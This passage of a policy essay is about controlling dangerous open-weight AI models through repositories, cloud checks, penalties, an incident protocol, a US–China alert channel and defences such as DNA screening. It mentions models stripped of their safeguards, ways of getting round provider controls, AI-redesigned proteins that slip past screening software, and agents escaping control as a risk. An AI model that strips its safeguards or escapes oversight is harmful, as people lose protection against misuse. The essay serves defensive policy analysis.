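After a model is published, the companies that store and run models have most of the remaining control over it. Repositories have removed listings, and in 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an offensive internet forum. Under an agreement, a repository could also hold any very large new model until it had checked for the panel's approval. Tse and colleagues report that the Chinese standards committee TC260 already wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules and tell downloaders which uses they prohibit.

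Altered copies make removal much harder. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when somebody modifies it and uploads the result. There may also be many copies. If people upload 300 stripped versions of a model and a repository finds 95 per cent of them, 15 remain, and an attacker needs only one. Removing a model from Hugging Face would achieve little if the same files stayed on ModelScope, a Chinese repository, so American and Chinese sites would have to act together.

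Cloud companies can check who rents their most powerful machines. This is most useful for the largest models, which are too big for an ordinary computer's memory. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. It had not adopted the rule by the end of 2025.

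Checks aimed at large customers would miss a person who rents a few machines for a weekend to ask a model about a pathogen. A cloud company could look for that person by scanning customers' files for known models with their safeguards removed, but then hospitals and banks would lose the privacy that led them to choose an open model. A more reasonable policy would be for cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone renting enough memory to run a model above the threshold, and to inspect files only with a court order or after a specific alert.

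Inference providers are in the best position to notice misuse because they run the model and can see the requests. They can refuse to host versions stripped of their safeguards, add their own filters and suspend customers who keep asking for help with a weapon. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants them to vet customers who run stripped models at scale. Users could avoid these controls by going to a provider in a permissive country that offers a stripped frontier model to anyone with an account. Other governments could block payments to such a provider or put pressure on the data centre that houses its machines, but they would first have to find it.

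None of these measures affects private copies. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody put them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent removal requests, but people kept their copies. The measures still force an attacker to find a copy, buy hardware or deal with an unfamiliar host. Each step takes time and gives the police a chance to notice.

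### Penalties

| Penalty | Who could impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A public finding of breach | The panel | Many customers won't care |
| Suspension from a service | Repositories and cloud companies | The developer can use another service |
| A fine or loss of licence | The developer's own government | It may protect a national champion |
| Exclusion from a market | Other governments | People can still download the model |
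| Loss of access to shared tests and withheld models | The other members | It also ends useful safety work |
| Criminal charges | National courts | The accused may be abroad, and intent is hard to prove |

A fine deters a company only if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the company gains from the breach. If publishing without approval is worth $200 million to a developer, a fine slightly above that should be enough, because everyone will see the release. If hiding a test result is worth the same amount and investigators catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed $800 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $60 million for a company with $2 billion in revenue. Fines should therefore be largest for the breaches that are hardest to detect, and managers who knowingly falsify a safety test should risk prison.

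The developer's own government can impose the harshest penalties but has the most reason to be lenient. The agreement could reduce this problem by setting minimum penalties in advance and requiring each government to explain publicly any decision not to apply them. It would also have to specify who is liable when somebody else modifies a model to do harm, which Tse and colleagues consider unsettled. The fairest rule is probably to hold a developer liable for later modifications only if it released the model without the panel's approval.

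Retaliating in kind would be a poor penalty. If a Chinese company published a dangerous model and the United States responded by letting American developers do the same, terrorists would have two dangerous models. The threat might deter a breach, but carrying it out would make everyone less safe. It would be better to suspend the offending country's access to withheld models and jointly funded work, and to keep the limits on release unless breaches continued. Members would have to keep exchanging warnings throughout, since they would need them most after a breach.

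### The first days after a dangerous release

Suppose that three days after an open-weight model is released, a laboratory finds that the model gives novices serious help with a pathogen. The laboratory should first tell a named contact in its own government, who tells the panel and the other members. The first alert should be private, because attackers would learn from a public one which model to download. It can't stay private for long, because people will keep downloading the model.

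When someone reports that a public model is dangerous, repositories and inference providers should withdraw it within hours, before anyone has confirmed the finding. A takedown can be reversed, unlike a release, so if the model turns out to be harmless, its users lose only a few days of access. The withdrawal should lapse after, say, 72 hours unless testers confirm the danger, so that a government or competitor can't use false alarms to suppress a model.

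A joint assessment would be easier for an openly released model than for a closed one, because American and Chinese laboratories could run the same tests on the same public files without revealing any company's secrets. But AISI and CAISI needed about a week for even a narrow test of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, so a 72-hour check would be possible only with tasks and staff ready beforehand. The check should determine only whether the model clearly exceeds the threshold.

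Defenders need a warning while the tests are still running. DNA suppliers can recheck recent orders, hospitals can watch for unusual cases, and software maintainers can fix the flaws that a model is good at exploiting. The warning should tell them what to look for without describing how to carry out an attack. Developers of closed models can help by watching for abuse of their own comparable services, which Tse and colleagues suggest as a way to infer what people may be doing with downloaded models.

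If the testers confirm the danger, the takedown becomes permanent, and the members rely on other defences because they can't retrieve copies that have already been downloaded. Investigators then find out whether the developer broke the rules, tested carelessly or missed something that nobody had known to look for. In the last case, the members should change the test and not penalise the developer.

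The first sign of a biological attack might be a cluster of sick people, and weeks could pass before anyone suspected a deliberate release, let alone the use of AI. Doctors and health officials would have to act without knowing the cause. They could not wait for investigators to identify the attacker, since that can take years. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters.

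Investigators would still need evidence of AI's role to learn whether other people could repeat the attack. They would want the attacker's devices and any records held by inference providers. If a provider deletes its records after 30 days and the attacker planned for six months, most of the evidence will be gone. The agreement should require providers to preserve relevant records as soon as they receive an alert, and to keep records longer when they have flagged a request as dangerous.

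### What the US–China channel has settled

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September would be the natural way to send such an alert. EconoTimes reports that Scott Bessent has said the channel should let either side quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports that in September Bessent also hoped to agree on protocols for the main AI risks, including non-state actors and agents that escape control. Those risks would include an open model that helps terrorists.

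Little else is settled. In mid-November Bessent still described a shared warning channel as something the United States hoped to build, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Neither government is known to have announced since then that the channel is operating.

The governments have not said publicly what counts as a serious incident. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes disagreement over who decides that something is a serious threat to national security, and whether one side can set the alert threshold alone. China wants the two sides to have equal say, which is reasonable, but they could avoid much of the argument by listing specific events in advance. For a release agreement, the list might include the theft of withheld weights, a public model that exceeds the agreement's threshold, and a mass-casualty attack in which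 AI may have helped.

Bessent's wording, a duty to report incidents involving one's own models, also would not clearly cover an American laboratory that finds a danger in a Chinese open-weight model. That may well be the more common case, since anyone can test an open model and may find a problem its developer missed. The channel should therefore let either government report a danger in any model.

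Staffing is just as unclear. Bessent leads on the American side, but Huxiu reports that China has not said who would represent it. The dialogue began within the trade talks, but trade officials are the wrong people to judge an urgent report about a virus. The two governments could copy the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. These had staff on duty around the clock and exchanged notifications in standard formats. An AI version would also need a testing laboratory on call in each country.

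The governments also have not said what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that in the spring an American military analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the report. The Pentagon declined to comment. An alert should therefore include the evidence for it and the sender's level of confidence, and the receiver should check it before acting.

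A channel between governments is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments could guard against a repeat by having technical staff exchange routine messages every week, so that an urgent message doesn't need a political decision to open the channel.

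### Defences that work whatever developers release

In the second edition of the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added society's resilience to AI-related harm as a fourth main area of research. They concluded from the growing number of incidents that prevention alone was not enough. Good defences work regardless of which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

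Screening synthetic DNA orders is the most important of these for biological weapons. Companies make DNA to order, and someone who can't get a dangerous virus any other way might try to build one from it. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences and, if it matches, check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. This denies the attacker a physical material that AI can't supply.

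Many large DNA suppliers voluntarily screen orders. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have often estimated that they hold about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. They may stop a smaller share of attackers, because an attacker can look for a supplier in the other 20 per cent. A customer refused by one company can also try another, since suppliers don't routinely tell one another about suspicious orders. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, and not all of these screen what they make.

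Screening can also fail when companies do it. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the improved versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The study was done on computers, so it doesn't show whether the undetected designs would have been harmful.

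Governments have been slow to require DNA suppliers to screen orders. A 2024 US framework would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it would not have covered private buyers who used no federal money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would require suppliers to screen. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the proposal would need approval from the European Parliament and member states to become law. Britain published non-binding guidance in 2024. A useful law would cover every supplier and every new DNA-making machine, and would require regular tests with disguised orders.

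For cyberattacks, the equivalent defence is to find and repair software flaws before attackers use them. AI has made finding them much faster. According to Bengio and colleagues, it abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Repairs can then fall behind. If a team that received and fixed 100 flaws a month now receives 1,100 and doubles its output, its backlog grows by 900 a month. Governments could pay maintainers of widely used free software, many of whom are volunteers, and help hospitals and utilities install the fixes. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers were due from September 2026 to report within 24 hours any flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which helps others decide what to fix first.

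Disease surveillance limits the harm after an attacker has released a pathogen. Health agencies can test sewage or samples from travellers for genetic material, including from pathogens that nobody was looking for. If an outbreak doubles every three days, detecting it nine days sooner means responding when it is one-eighth the size. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. Many countries lack the laboratories to detect such an event early. The United States, which has some of the best laboratories, left the organization in January 2026. Early detection helps only if hospitals have protective equipment and manufacturers can quickly produce tests and vaccines.

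### Should defences come first?

Governments have a strong reason to put defences such as DNA screening ahead of release rules. Screening works against an expert who uses no AI, a thief with stolen model weights and a terrorist using a model from outside the agreement. It also lets hospitals and start-ups keep using the open models they rely on. A country can start screening without waiting for China or anyone else, although attackers may order DNA from abroad until other countries screen too.

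The usual reply is that delaying a release gives time to build defences. A rough calculation can compare the effects of delay and screening. Suppose that a dangerous model will become public in three months, or in ten if every American and Chinese developer holds back, as in the earlier example of holdouts. Suppose also that governments need 24 months to make screening nearly universal, and that it then removes 80 per cent of the added risk. The table adds up the risk over five years, counting each month the model is public as 1 without screening and 0.2 with it.

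| Policy | Total risk over five years |
|---|---|
| Neither | 57 |
| Seven-month delay only | 50 |
| Universal screening only | 28.2 |
| Both | 21.2 |

With these assumptions, screening alone cuts the total by half and delay alone by about an eighth. Most of the benefit therefore comes from defences, as people who want them first argue. Adding the delay to screening removes a quarter of the remaining risk, because it covers months when the defences aren't ready. The delay removes the same seven points however well screening works, provided that screening takes at least ten months to introduce. If governments introduced it sooner, the delay would remove less.

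Unlike DNA screening, delaying a model's release also helps with attacks that don't need synthetic DNA, such as those using chemicals or a natural pathogen. But governments could waste the delay. Officials missed a 90-day deadline for new American screening rules in 2025, and seven more months would have achieved little if they had spent them the same way. Members could address this by setting a date in the agreement by which each country must require its DNA suppliers to screen. The two policies mostly need different people and budgets, so a government that can't yet get its rivals to restrict releases has no good reason to wait before passing a screening law.
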